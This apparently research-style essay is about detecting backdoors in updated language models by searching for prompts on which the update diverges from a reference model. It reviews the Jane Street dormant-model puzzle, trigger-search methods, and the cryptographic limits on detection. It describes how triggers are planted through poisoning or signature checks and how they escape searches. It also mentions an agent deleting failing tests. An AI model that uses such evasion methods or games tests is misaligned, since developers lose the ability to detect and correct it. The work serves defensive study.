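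| M1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | The next state of the board | 3 |
| M2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| M3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Entrants used many methods and had very different amounts of time and computing power, so these figures aren't success rates for any one method.

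### How entrants solved the warmup model

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes two friends' attempt at the puzzle. They first tried random prompts, which turned up nothing. They then built prompts from the tokens on which the warmup model diverged most from the original Qwen model, but these produced nothing unusual either.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the method, but it is weak evidence about a full search because the friends never optimized a prompt for divergence. Single tokens may also have been too short, since in a later experiment the token "PI" alone didn't produce the golden ratio, while a two-token prompt containing "pi" did.

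They had more success with weight amplification, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed:

amplified weights = original weights + α · (warmup weights − original weights).

With α = 1, this is the warmup model itself. The friends increased α and had the amplified model generate text without a user message, and it began to output the golden ratio. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes the same experiment by another entrant, who saw this consistently at an α of about 5. At 10, the text was mostly gibberish.

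The friends confirmed the payload with a search that maximized disagreement over answers instead of prompts. The program started from an empty conversation, repeatedly added the tokens that were most likely under the warmup model relative to the original, and kept the best few texts at each step. After about 100 tokens, several of these texts contained the golden ratio. The search used a reference but no target, so it is good evidence that disagreement between two models can lead to a payload. It was less helpful with the large models, where it mostly produced encyclopedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean and German. Jane Street later listed German text from M3 among the common false positives.

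The friends used GCG to look for a trigger, with the golden ratio as the target output. Starting from random tokens, GCG found prompts such as "(pi extraordinarily" and "Pi one", and longer ones that also contained "pi". None of these was the actual trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, but a reader could guess the subject from them. Among these tests, this is the clearest case of a gradient search leading to the theme of an unknown trigger, although another method had to find the payload first.

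The backdoor was probably easier to find because it was badly made. Jane Street acknowledged that general mentions of pi often set it off. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, Jane Street's thread for entrants, one participant reported testing the official trigger with pi to several lengths, with and without the usual system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). The model recited the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 sampled answers, and never when it always chose the most likely token. Other prompts produced the golden ratio reliably.

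A search for divergence would therefore be unlikely to end at the official trigger. If the original model would recite the golden ratio once in 10^12 tries, a prompt that brings it out in 8 of 1,200 answers adds only about 0.14 nats of divergence, while one that brings it out every time adds 27.6 nats. The search would tend to end at the accidental trigger, from which a reviewer would still learn what the payload is here and probably that it has to do with pi.

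### How an entrant solved M1

*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one entrant spent weeks studying the large models' answers and activations without success. Greedy searches for prompts also failed. On the last day, the entrant compared the models' weights with those of DeepSeek-V3.

The comparison used singular value decomposition, which breaks a change in the weights into directions and orders them by strength. The entrant looked for tokens whose embeddings lay closest to the strongest directions, because the weight change should affect these tokens most. In three early layers of M1, several of the top tokens contained "O" or ".O". The entrant gave lists of such tokens to Gemini, which soon suggested the Game of Life.

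When the prompt was a small board of dots and Os, M1 counted the live neighbours of every cell and wrote the correct next board. M2 described the same board as a diamond-like shape. M1 did not produce the next board when the prompt began with "Solve this:" or used X instead of O. These controls were convincing because they showed an elaborate behaviour that was specific to one model and hard to explain as an ordinary reaction to the prompt.

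The approach was unusually direct because it recovered the trigger from the weights without first finding the payload. But a person or another model had to recognize a pattern in a noisy list. Kruger made the same kind of comparison and saw the same dots and Os, but discarded them as noise because they are common tokens, and found "October" more promising.

### Convincing wrong answers

In March, Kruger announced triggers for all three large models. The main test was to ask a model to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times. Each model refused until Kruger added a particular system prompt. For M1 this was "Current date: October 2025". Six other months of 2025 and October of three other years had no effect. For M2 and M3, the system prompts told the model that it was "Edward Earth" or "The Dormant One".

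All three answers were wrong. Kruger concluded in May that the models had just been playing along with the system prompts, as the original DeepSeek-V3 had already learned to do. Running the same prompts on DeepSeek-V3 would probably have revealed this. Kruger had made that comparison for another test, in which M1 wrote code that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. DeepSeek-V3 wrote such code too, so Kruger had rightly discounted the result.

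Testing similar prompts wasn't enough to prevent mistakes. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made M1 write login code that compared passwords in plain text. Without a system prompt, it used hashed passwords, which are safer. Removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 restored the safer code. This closely resembled a known type of backdoor, in which a model writes insecure code in a certain year. But "Hello." also made M1 write the insecure code, and the planted trigger turned out to be unrelated. Ordinary models can evidently be sensitive to tiny changes in a prompt.

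The same entrant also wrote requests for poems in the format of a software command. M2 answered in a similar format when the subject was spring or the ocean, but not when it was autumn or Paris. M1 gave the same kind of answer to the spring request, so the entrant concluded that it was not a trigger specific to M2.

The two friends who had found the golden ratio ran the most thorough controls on optimized triggers. They amplified selected parts of the large models' weights and looked for words that the models then repeated. These words suggested that the payloads were endless repetitions of "ODE" for M1, "Secret" for M2 and "REF" for M3. They used GCG to find a trigger for each, and the triggers were mostly jumbles of words, code and punctuation in several languages.

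They then swapped the payloads, for instance searching for a trigger that would make M1 repeat "Secret". GCG did much worse on the swapped pairs, and it found no reliable triggers for any of the payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3. In another control, they applied the whole procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base version, a pair with no known backdoor, and found neither a coherent payload nor a trigger that worked across different questions.

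The results passed these controls, but the friends were wrong about M1, whose payload had nothing to do with repeating "ODE". They had expressed less confidence in their answers for M1 and M2 than for M3. Jane Street hasn't disclosed the payloads for M2 and M3, so nobody outside the firm can fully check those answers.

The controls showed that the triggers depended on something the fine-tuning had changed. They couldn't show that this was the planted backdoor, because fine-tuning also has side effects, and amplifying the weights tenfold exaggerates those too. The Qwen comparison was meant to rule them out, but it used a much smaller model with different training. A better control would have been a copy of DeepSeek-V3 fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. The entrants had no such copy, but a developer checking its own update could train one.

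## Does a high-divergence prompt reveal a change that matters?

High divergence alone doesn't show that a change matters, because a search that maximizes divergence always returns its highest-scoring prompt, even if the update is harmless. The most similar published method, *DriftScope* (2026), compares an image generator with a fine-tuned version of it. It optimizes a prompt so that the two models' attention maps, which link words to parts of the image, differ as much as possible. It then ranks words by how far their visual meaning has shifted, and some word will rank first whatever the fine-tuning did.

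A change to the weights usually alters the outputs slightly on almost every prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and compared the log-probabilities of the first token of the answer. This was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, even though the letter was unrelated to the training data. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only slightly better.

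The largest disagreement also grows with the number of prompts searched. Suppose a harmless update has a median divergence of 0.01 nats, and the logarithm of the divergence is normally distributed, with each standard deviation multiplying the divergence by three. One prompt in a thousand then exceeds 0.3 nats, one in a million exceeds 1.9, and one in a billion exceeds 7.3. Nobody knows the real distribution, but a thorough search could plausibly find several nats of divergence in a harmless update.

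A high score can come from a near-tie between tokens, text that neither model learned to handle, an intended improvement, or an unintended change that appears only under certain conditions. The search is meant to find unintended changes, but its score doesn't distinguish them from the other causes.

### Near-ties between tokens

When a model gives two tokens almost the same probability, a tiny change can reverse their order. If the software always picks the most likely token, the rest of the answer may then change too. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens without further training. They ran the same models in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 49% and 100% of the answers differed.

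The change of format altered 59 of one small model's 100 answers to mathematics problems. At the point where two answers diverged, the two highest logits were typically about 0.00001 apart, and in 30 cases they were exactly equal. In matched answers that agreed, the typical gap was 5.9. With a larger model, the change of format altered whether the final answer was correct on 19% of problems. Changing the type or number of graphics processors can also change answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

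KL divergence is much less sensitive to this than a comparison of the answers' text. If two tokens have probabilities p and 1 − p, and the update changes the gap between their logits by a small amount δ, the divergence is about

½ · p · (1 − p) · δ².

With δ = 0.1, this gives 0.00125 nats at an exact tie and 0.00005 nats when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. The divergence is 25 times higher at the tie, but negligible in both cases. Near-ties should therefore dominate a KL ranking only if the update changed little else.

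Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use near-ties to check whether a provider has changed the model behind a commercial service. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where at least two tokens tie for most likely. They then set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, as low as possible. The software divides the logits z by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities:

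P(v) = exp( z(v) / T ) / Σ exp( z(w) / T ), summed over every token w.

Suppose two tokens tie at 50% each and an update raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to 50.25%, a change that would take a very large number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. Chauvin and colleagues prove that for a border input, where the top tokens tie, almost any small change to the weights gives a ratio of signal to sampling noise that grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. For a prompt with a single leading token, the ratio shrinks to zero.

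The method needs only the text of the answers to find border inputs. It sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any that produce more than one answer. In tests on nine open models, it found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 prompts per model. To monitor a model, it records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then at every check draws three new answers to each and compares them with the recorded ones.

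This method had a ROC-AUC of 0.9 across various amounts of fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its changelog that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

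These results show that a prompt can be extremely sensitive to change and still give no information about whether the change matters. This is fine for Chauvin and colleagues, who want to detect any change, but a developer who has just trained an update already knows that the model changed and needs to know whether the change matters. A divergence search should therefore use a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, two models that gave different tokens the highest logit, each by a margin of only 0.01, would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

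Some close calls are less fragile. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), Hu, Jiang and colleagues used GCG to build prompts on which a model slightly prefers one of two tokens and assigns all others much lower probabilities. They used the preferences on about 300 such prompts to recognize models derived from the original. With access to token probabilities, they identified 90% to 97% of the descendants that had been trained further, with almost no false positives. Many of the preferences evidently survived much more than one training step, although the method doesn't need all of them to survive.

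### Text that neither model learned to handle

A garbled prompt may score highly because training did little to constrain either model's answers to such text, so even a harmless update could change those answers a lot. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how far two checkpoints diverge on gibberish.

In research on single models, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, optimized prompts to imitate the effect of ordinary ones. In the two models whose training data they could examine, the optimized prompts used rarer tokens. Melamed et al. suggest that the models may have learned less about these tokens, and that this gives the optimizer a stronger signal. Simple classifiers could also distinguish optimized from natural prompts with high accuracy, using the models' activations. A developer could use a similar classifier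 to mark the more artificial results of a divergence search.

But unreadable prompts can still have a meaning. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of short texts that two models could translate back into the originals. A sentence about the rising stock price of a company called GoldMine became a mixture of code, German and word fragments. They then asked five other models questions about the texts. The models answered 80% correctly from the garbled versions, 98% from the originals and 54% from versions with the words shuffled and extra symbols added. On simple mathematics problems, where picking out keywords is not enough, they answered 54% correctly from the garbled versions, 88% from the originals and 27% from the shuffled versions.

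In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed 208 optimized ten-token prompts that each made a model produce a particular continuation. They found that some tokens had no effect and others were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace. The rest were keywords, which only a few tokens could replace, usually ones with a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token mattered most and often led naturally into the continuation. Ordinary sentences had a similar structure, and the researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in them without changing the continuation.

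Optimized prompts do seem more fragile in one respect. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder in their earlier study, the answers generally changed more for optimized prompts than for natural ones. When they shuffled the tokens, optimized prompts were less sensitive than natural ones in the Pythia models but more sensitive in a Mistral model.

All of these prompts had to produce a sensible output from at least one model. A divergence search doesn't require this, so more of the unreadable prompts it finds may be arbitrary.

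### Intended and unintended changes

Many high-scoring prompts will reveal changes that the developers wanted. Suppose developers update a model with a new tax rate. If the updated model assigns the new figure a probability near 1 and the reference assigned it 1 in 1,000, the divergence is about 6.9 nats, as much as some backdoors would produce. Formatting changes can also fill the top of a ranking, as Kempf and colleagues found with Gemini.

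It would help to write down the expected changes before running the search, because a reviewer who decides only afterwards what was intended could justify almost any difference.

Some unintended changes are noise, like the few per cent of answers that flip when developers retrain a classifier with a different random seed. Changes that depend on a condition, such as the misaligned answers to questions about fishing, are more worrying because the model's behaviour changes in the same way whenever the condition holds.

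The divergence on a single prompt may come from several of these sources. Gibberish can contain a real trigger, and training for an intended improvement can cause an unintended change.

### Checking a prompt

A developer can investigate why a prompt scores high by rerunning, shortening and paraphrasing it, reading both models' full answers, and checking whether the effect generalizes. Researchers have tried several of these steps in other settings, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on the results of a divergence search.

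Repeating the measurement with fresh answers should remove scores that were high by chance, but running it again on the same machine may not expose a software problem. In Du and colleagues' tests, repeated runs gave identical results within one number format but not across formats. The developer should therefore also vary the number format and the number of prompts processed together, making the same change for both models. A real divergence of several nats should remain after these changes.

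Shortening the prompt shows which tokens the effect depends on. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time and could shorten 73% of their optimized prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens out of ten. The remaining tokens may still look meaningless, and shortening often turned ordinary sentences into disconnected words.

Paraphrasing the prompt tests whether the divergence depends on meaning or exact wording. If the prompt is unreadable, the developer could try many substitutes for each token, or ask the reference model to translate the prompt into plain English and test the translation. If related words preserve the divergence and unrelated words remove it, the divergence probably depends on the prompt's topic. A backdoor is still possible if no paraphrase preserves the divergence, because the trigger could be a password that works only in its exact wording.

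Reading full answers shows whether the difference has a practical effect. Answers can differ in wording and still do the same job. When Du and colleagues had a model write code in both number formats, the text was identical for only 26.2% of problems, but the two programs gave the same test result for 97.6%. But a small difference in wording can be serious, for instance if it removes a warning.

To see whether the effect generalizes, the developer can put the shortened phrase into unrelated requests and compare it with phrases that differ slightly. Suppose a garbled prompt has a divergence of 9 nats and shortens to "invoice Lisbon bank", while "a bill from a Portuguese supplier" has a divergence of 7 nats and "a bill from a Norwegian supplier" has 0.05. If the reference model advises users to confirm any change of bank details by phone, and the updated model omits this advice whenever the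 supplier is Portuguese, the search has found a change that matters.

These checks can't show whether somebody planted the change. Several wrong answers in the Jane Street puzzle passed careful controls because the fine-tuning also had side effects. This matters less to a developer checking an update, who would want to fix a harmful side effect too.

### Control updates

A developer can check whether a high score is unusual by training several harmless control updates from the same reference and running the same search on each. Every search uses the same objective, starting prompts, number of restarts and number of steps. The restarts and steps have to match because a longer search will usually find a higher maximum. No published study seems to have tried this with a divergence search.

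Suppose the searches on nine controls give maxima of

5.1, 5.8, 6.0, 6.3, 6.6, 6.9, 7.2, 7.7 and 8.4 nats.

A maximum of 8.0 for the real update would then be unremarkable, while 14.2 would stand out. If the update were harmless and otherwise similar to the controls, each of the ten models would be equally likely to have the highest maximum. Raising an alarm whenever the update has the highest maximum would give a false alarm for 10% of such updates. Reducing this rate to 5% by ranking alone would take 19 controls, and 1% would take 99.

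A threshold based on the spread of the scores needs fewer controls but more assumptions. Hu and colleagues set theirs in this way, although they used unrelated models instead of harmless updates:

threshold = mean + z · standard deviation.

The nine maxima have a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so with z = 3 the threshold is 9.7 nats. This calculation assumes a bell curve, but maxima often have a longer tail of high values, so the real rate of false alarms could be higher than the formula predicts.

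Comparing a model with itself can't replace these controls. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 comparisons of each original model with itself to measure how much its outputs vary when the model hasn't changed. That is the right baseline for deciding whether a model has changed at all, but not for deciding whether it has changed more than ordinary training would change it, which is the question here.

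The controls can mislead if they change the reference model by more or less than the update does. If they had a tenth as much training, their maxima might all be below 3 nats, and a harmless update that reached 7 would look alarming. If they had far more training, their maxima might reach 15, and a backdoor that scored 12 would look normal. A quick check is to compare average divergence from the reference on typical prompts, which should be roughly the same for the controls and the update.

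If the update trained the model on German tax law but the controls were trained on English conversation, the search may flag German tax questions only because no control changed on those questions. Using the update's own data would avoid this, but any poisoned examples would give the controls the same backdoor and raise the threshold. A compromise is to use data on the same subjects from sources that the developer has reviewed or trusts more.

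It also helps to score the update's best prompt on the controls. If the controls also diverge from the reference on it, almost any training probably changes the answer to that prompt. A low score on the controls suggests that the change is specific to the update, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the search chose the prompt to maximize the update's divergence. The developer should therefore also score each control's best prompt on the other controls, to see how much a prompt's score normally drops on a model it wasn't chosen for.

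All this takes a lot of computation. Each 500-step run takes about 512,000 forward passes, so 100 restarts on the update and on each of nine controls would take about 512 million, plus the computation needed to train the controls. A developer who updates a model often could reuse the controls for several updates of similar size and content.

### When a model is updated repeatedly

Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss a change that builds up gradually. Suppose a model either refuses a certain harmful request or complies with it, and its chance of complying rises over five updates. The vetted reference complies once in 1,000 attempts.

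| Version | Chance of complying | KL from predecessor (nats) | KL from vetted reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.22 | 2.76 |

In an invented example with five successive updates, no single update moves the model by more than 0.22 nats, so a search could easily overlook each one among ordinary differences. But the fifth version differs from the vetted reference by 2.76 nats, about seven times the sum of the five steps. The formula for KL divergence allows the total to exceed the sum of the steps.

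The vetted reference also gives the developer another chance to find a backdoor that an earlier search missed. If version 1 contains the backdoor and version 2 keeps it, both will respond to the trigger in the same way, so comparing them won't expose it. Comparing version 2 with the vetted reference can still reveal it.

Comparing the updated model with its predecessor is still useful because there are fewer intended changes between them, and because it shows which update introduced a problem. Differences from the vetted reference accumulate with every version, so a search against that reference will return more and more improvements that the developer already knows about. That search also needs its own control models, trained about as much as all the updates combined.

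The developer may eventually vet a newer version and make it the reference. Anything the vetting missed then becomes part of the standard for later comparisons, so it would be sensible to keep the old reference and occasionally search against it too.

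## Which changes does the search miss?

A search misses a change if none of the prompts it is allowed to try triggers that change. It can also miss one when such a prompt exists but nothing guides the search from ordinary prompts towards it. More computing power doesn't help with the first problem and often helps very little with the second.

### A trigger with no partial signal

Suppose an updated model answers every prompt exactly as its reference does, unless the prompt contains the phrase "copper lantern Tuesday". Each word is one token, and the answers differ only if all three appear consecutively in this order. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, ordered triples, and only one of them is the trigger.

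Both models give the same answer to "copper lantern" and to "copper lantern Monday". The divergence and its gradient are therefore zero on both prompts, so nothing favours "Tuesday" over the other 49,999 tokens and the search in effect picks tokens at random. A GCG run with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step tests 256,000 prompts. Replacing one token creates at most three new triples of neighbouring tokens, so a run covers at most 768,000 triples. Covering every possible triple would take more than 160 million runs.

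Now suppose that each trigger token placed in its correct position raises the divergence by 0.1 nats. A program could try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best one, and do the same for the second and third positions. It would find the trigger after at most 150,000 prompts, fewer than a single GCG run tests.

In intermediate cases, one correct token has no effect but two neighbouring ones do, so the search has to find one of 2.5 billion ordered pairs. A run covers at most 512,000 pairs, so covering all 2.5 billion would take about 4,900 runs. This is expensive, but a large developer could afford it.

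In a real update, the divergence at "copper lantern" would be small rather than zero, but ordinary differences between the models could still mask the trigger's contribution.

### How much planted triggers leak

Most planted triggers that researchers have tested leak, but by very different amounts. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of their DEPLOYMENT trigger, they saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a developer can't predict how much a trigger in its own model would leak.

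In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the full phrase "tell me seriously" produced the planted result on 99% of film reviews, while "seriously" alone did so on 21%. Including more of the phrase could raise that lower rate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful answers from backdoored Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models. Some of these words may have been ordinary jailbreaks, but any that work only on the altered model would give a divergence search another target.

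The most encouraging results are for triggers made of several strings that must all be present. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained models of seven to nine billion parameters to write "I HATE YOU" only when a prompt contained all of *k* chosen strings. The training data included prompts with only some of the strings, so that the models would learn not to respond to partial triggers. Kaneko then used PICCOLO, the text scanner from 2022, to look for strings that made the "I HATE YOU" output more likely, and built test prompts from its suggestions. A second model was trained on these prompts, and on whether each one set off the backdoor, to tell triggers from other inputs.

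With one or two strings, this worked as well as if Kaneko had supplied the correct labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and at ten, most failed. The scanner must therefore have found prompts that met conditions with as many as eight parts, which would be practically impossible by guessing.

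PICCOLO searched with a known payload, which gives a much earlier signal than KL divergence does. The searches in *ContextBench* also had a known payload, but they still missed both of the longer passwords. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that greedy trigger searches from random starting points stalled at scores 2.4 to 5,700 times lower than the true trigger's, because the objective was largely flat away from that trigger.

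### Dates, topics and tone

Many triggers are conditions that different wordings can satisfy, rather than particular strings. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes triggers that depend on a text's topic or grammatical structure, and others spread over several turns of a conversation. These conditions are easier to meet than an exact phrase like "copper lantern Tuesday", but a search that builds prompts from individual tokens may never produce a wording that meets them.

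A date is the simplest example. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first film. It had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour, neither of which was written out in the training data.

"The year is 1984" fits into a 20-token prompt, but the search may have no gradual increase in disagreement to follow, because 1983 need not have any effect. A developer can instead try every year. Even testing every day of 30 years takes about 11,000 prompts, or 22,000 forward passes if the comparison covers only the first token of the answer. A 500-step GCG run with two models takes more than 20 times as many. The developer has to think of testing dates beforehand, but doesn't have to guess how they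 will affect the model.

The prompt may also imply the date instead of stating it. The *ContextBench* model that responds to news from after July 2023 has to recognize the events in a headline, so a list of dates might not trigger the response. Recent headlines would be better starting prompts for finding such a trigger than random tokens, which contain no facts about the world.

Some conditions combine a topic with an attitude. Qin and colleagues trained a model to give a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned astrology and used prophetic language. It gave that reply to 91 of 100 such prompts and to none of 100 ordinary ones. Another model responded only to prompts about both fruit and snow sports. A third, the simplest, refused any request related to fruit.

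Qin and colleagues first tried a search without a target. It looked for a change of limited size to the activations in an early layer that would alter the later activations as much as possible. This failed even on the fruit model. Some of the changes produced the planted refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and the researchers couldn't interpret the changes. They weren't surprised, because a large effect on the activations may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

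This result is discouraging for a divergence search, but the experiment compared a model with an altered run of itself. Any strong change to the activations would score highly, including one that makes the text incoherent. Comparing an updated model with its reference should remove some of these changes, since the same change would disrupt both models.

When Qin and colleagues gave the search the fixed reply as a target, it worked on all three models. For the model with the double condition, one method found snow first, then found fruit after they switched to prompts about snow. One researcher built the astrology model's backdoor, and another, who knew only the reply, worked out the trigger from features for astrological signs and divine guidance. But the replies contained hints, such as "I don't like fruit". In a more realistic case, a model had learned from invented documents that people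 with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search started from the warning about bananas and never found peanuts.

Some changes appear only when a prompt has both a particular topic and a particular tone. A short prompt can have both, but a string of unrelated word fragments that mentions astrology can hardly sound prophetic. A search is therefore more likely to find these changes if it penalizes disfluent prompts or has a language model write them.

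### What the template excludes

A search varies some tokens and keeps the rest of the input, called the template, fixed. The template is typically just an empty or standard system prompt and the formatting around the user's message. The search can't find a change that appears only under a condition the template rules out, no matter how many times it is restarted.

A search that never changes the system prompt might miss misalignment like that found by Dubiński and colleagues. They drew misaligned answers from models trained partly on insecure code by using a system prompt that told the model to answer inside a Python string. They also studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add a statement to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour acceptable, so that the model won't learn to misbehave in general. The resulting models did well on standard questions, but system prompts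 that resembled the added statement brought the misalignment back, even when they were innocent or had the opposite meaning. Adding some searchable tokens to the system prompt takes little extra compute.

Changes that appear only in long conversations are harder to find. A search over 20-token messages will never meet a condition such as "the conversation has passed 8,000 tokens". *MetaBackdoor*, a paper listed by Microsoft Research in 2026, studies triggers based on positional encoding, the part of a model that represents where each token stands in the text. These triggers need not involve any particular words. Putting ordinary text of various lengths before the searched tokens partly addresses the problem. Each model can process this text once and reuse the result for every candidate, so testing many candidates remains practical.

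If a trigger is spread over several user messages, the template needs searchable tokens in each message. It also needs assistant replies between those messages, and they must be the same for both models for the comparison to be fair. Those replies will differ slightly from what at least one of the models would write, which may itself add some divergence.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, also read web pages, files and error messages. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) mentions BadAgent, an earlier attack whose trigger can appear in the user's message or in the agent's environment. The model receives tool output as text, so a developer can place searchable tokens in an invented file or web page. States that take many steps to reach are much harder to search for. For example, an agent might delete a failing test only after three failed attempts to repair the program,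 and no short user message will create this situation. The developer could instead stop recordings of real agent sessions at many points and compare the two models' next actions. The search could then vary parts of the sessions with the highest divergence.

The search can miss changes in behaviour that depend on something other than the input. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's behaviour can depend on the software that runs it, even with identical weights and input. *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues) describes models that begin to misbehave only after further fine-tuning, so no prompt to the earlier checkpoint would reveal the behaviour.

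### What cryptography makes impossible

The obstacles so far are practical, and a better search or template might overcome them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents an obstacle that follows from a theorem. In its example, a bank pays a malicious outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to change any decision later by slightly altering the application.

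The main construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The company builds this check into the classifier, which then treats part of every application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the company's mechanism makes the decision. Otherwise the classifier works as before.

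Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find a single input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even with the altered classifier's complete description. A divergence search tries to find such inputs, and having the reference doesn't help.

A trigger that must pass a signature check is harder to find than the three-token trigger. A model that responds to "copper lantern Tuesday" must represent those words in its weights in some form, so a person who understood the weights well enough could read them out. A model with a signature check contains only the public key, so even someone who understood its weights perfectly couldn't get a trigger from them.

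The theorem rests on three premises:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.
- The searcher has realistic limits on computing time.
- Whoever made the change could build any mechanism into the model and kept a secret.

The last premise matters most for an update. The result also protects only the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the model's structure, so a developer might notice the tampering without being able to activate it.

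A second construction hides the tampering as well. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The malicious company follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from an honest model, even with all the weights and training data.

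Language models are different because training adjusts all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers could survive such training. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the focus on relatively simple models as a limitation that came with the mathematical rigour. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) applies the cryptographic idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and presents backdoors that a defender can't trigger.

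### When a defence is possible

Because of such results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender receives an input and only has to decide whether it is a trigger. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*, which answers each input with 0 or 1.
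2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** that differs from *f* on x* and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with x*, and has to say which.

The attacker in this game can change the function in any way but can't choose the trigger. An attacker who chose the trigger could make the two cases look identical, and the defender could then do no better than guess.

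With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the allowed functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender draws random examples of the received function's answers, learns a new function from them, and evaluates it on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. The examples rarely include an input whose answer the attacker changed, so most of the new functions give the original answer.

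Rarity therefore helps this defender, although it makes a trigger harder to find by searching. But the condition is strict. If *d* were ten billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in ten billion.

With realistic limits on computing time, the defence still works for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, but not for the class of all functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute. The proof of the second result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing.

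The defender in this game never sees *f* and *f\** together, but a developer with a vetted reference can run both on the same input and compare the answers. That comparison would decide the game immediately, though a real update also differs from its reference in many harmless ways. A reference therefore makes it much easier to recognize a trigger when somebody uses it, but against the signature construction it doesn't help the developer find the trigger beforehand.

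### What poisoned data can install

Many attackers can't edit a model's weights and can only slip bad examples into its training data. Kaneko shows that these attackers can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Suppose training on *m* labelled examples produces a model that responds to nearly all triggers and almost nothing else. That model is a classifier for triggers, so anyone with *m* such examples can obtain an equally good one by running the same training.

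The proof assumes that the secret rule affects training only through the labels. The rule must not directly change the weights, influence the random numbers, or affect the choice of training inputs beyond their general distribution. The proof also assumes that the defender has labelled examples that include triggers.

Kaneko tested this on lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

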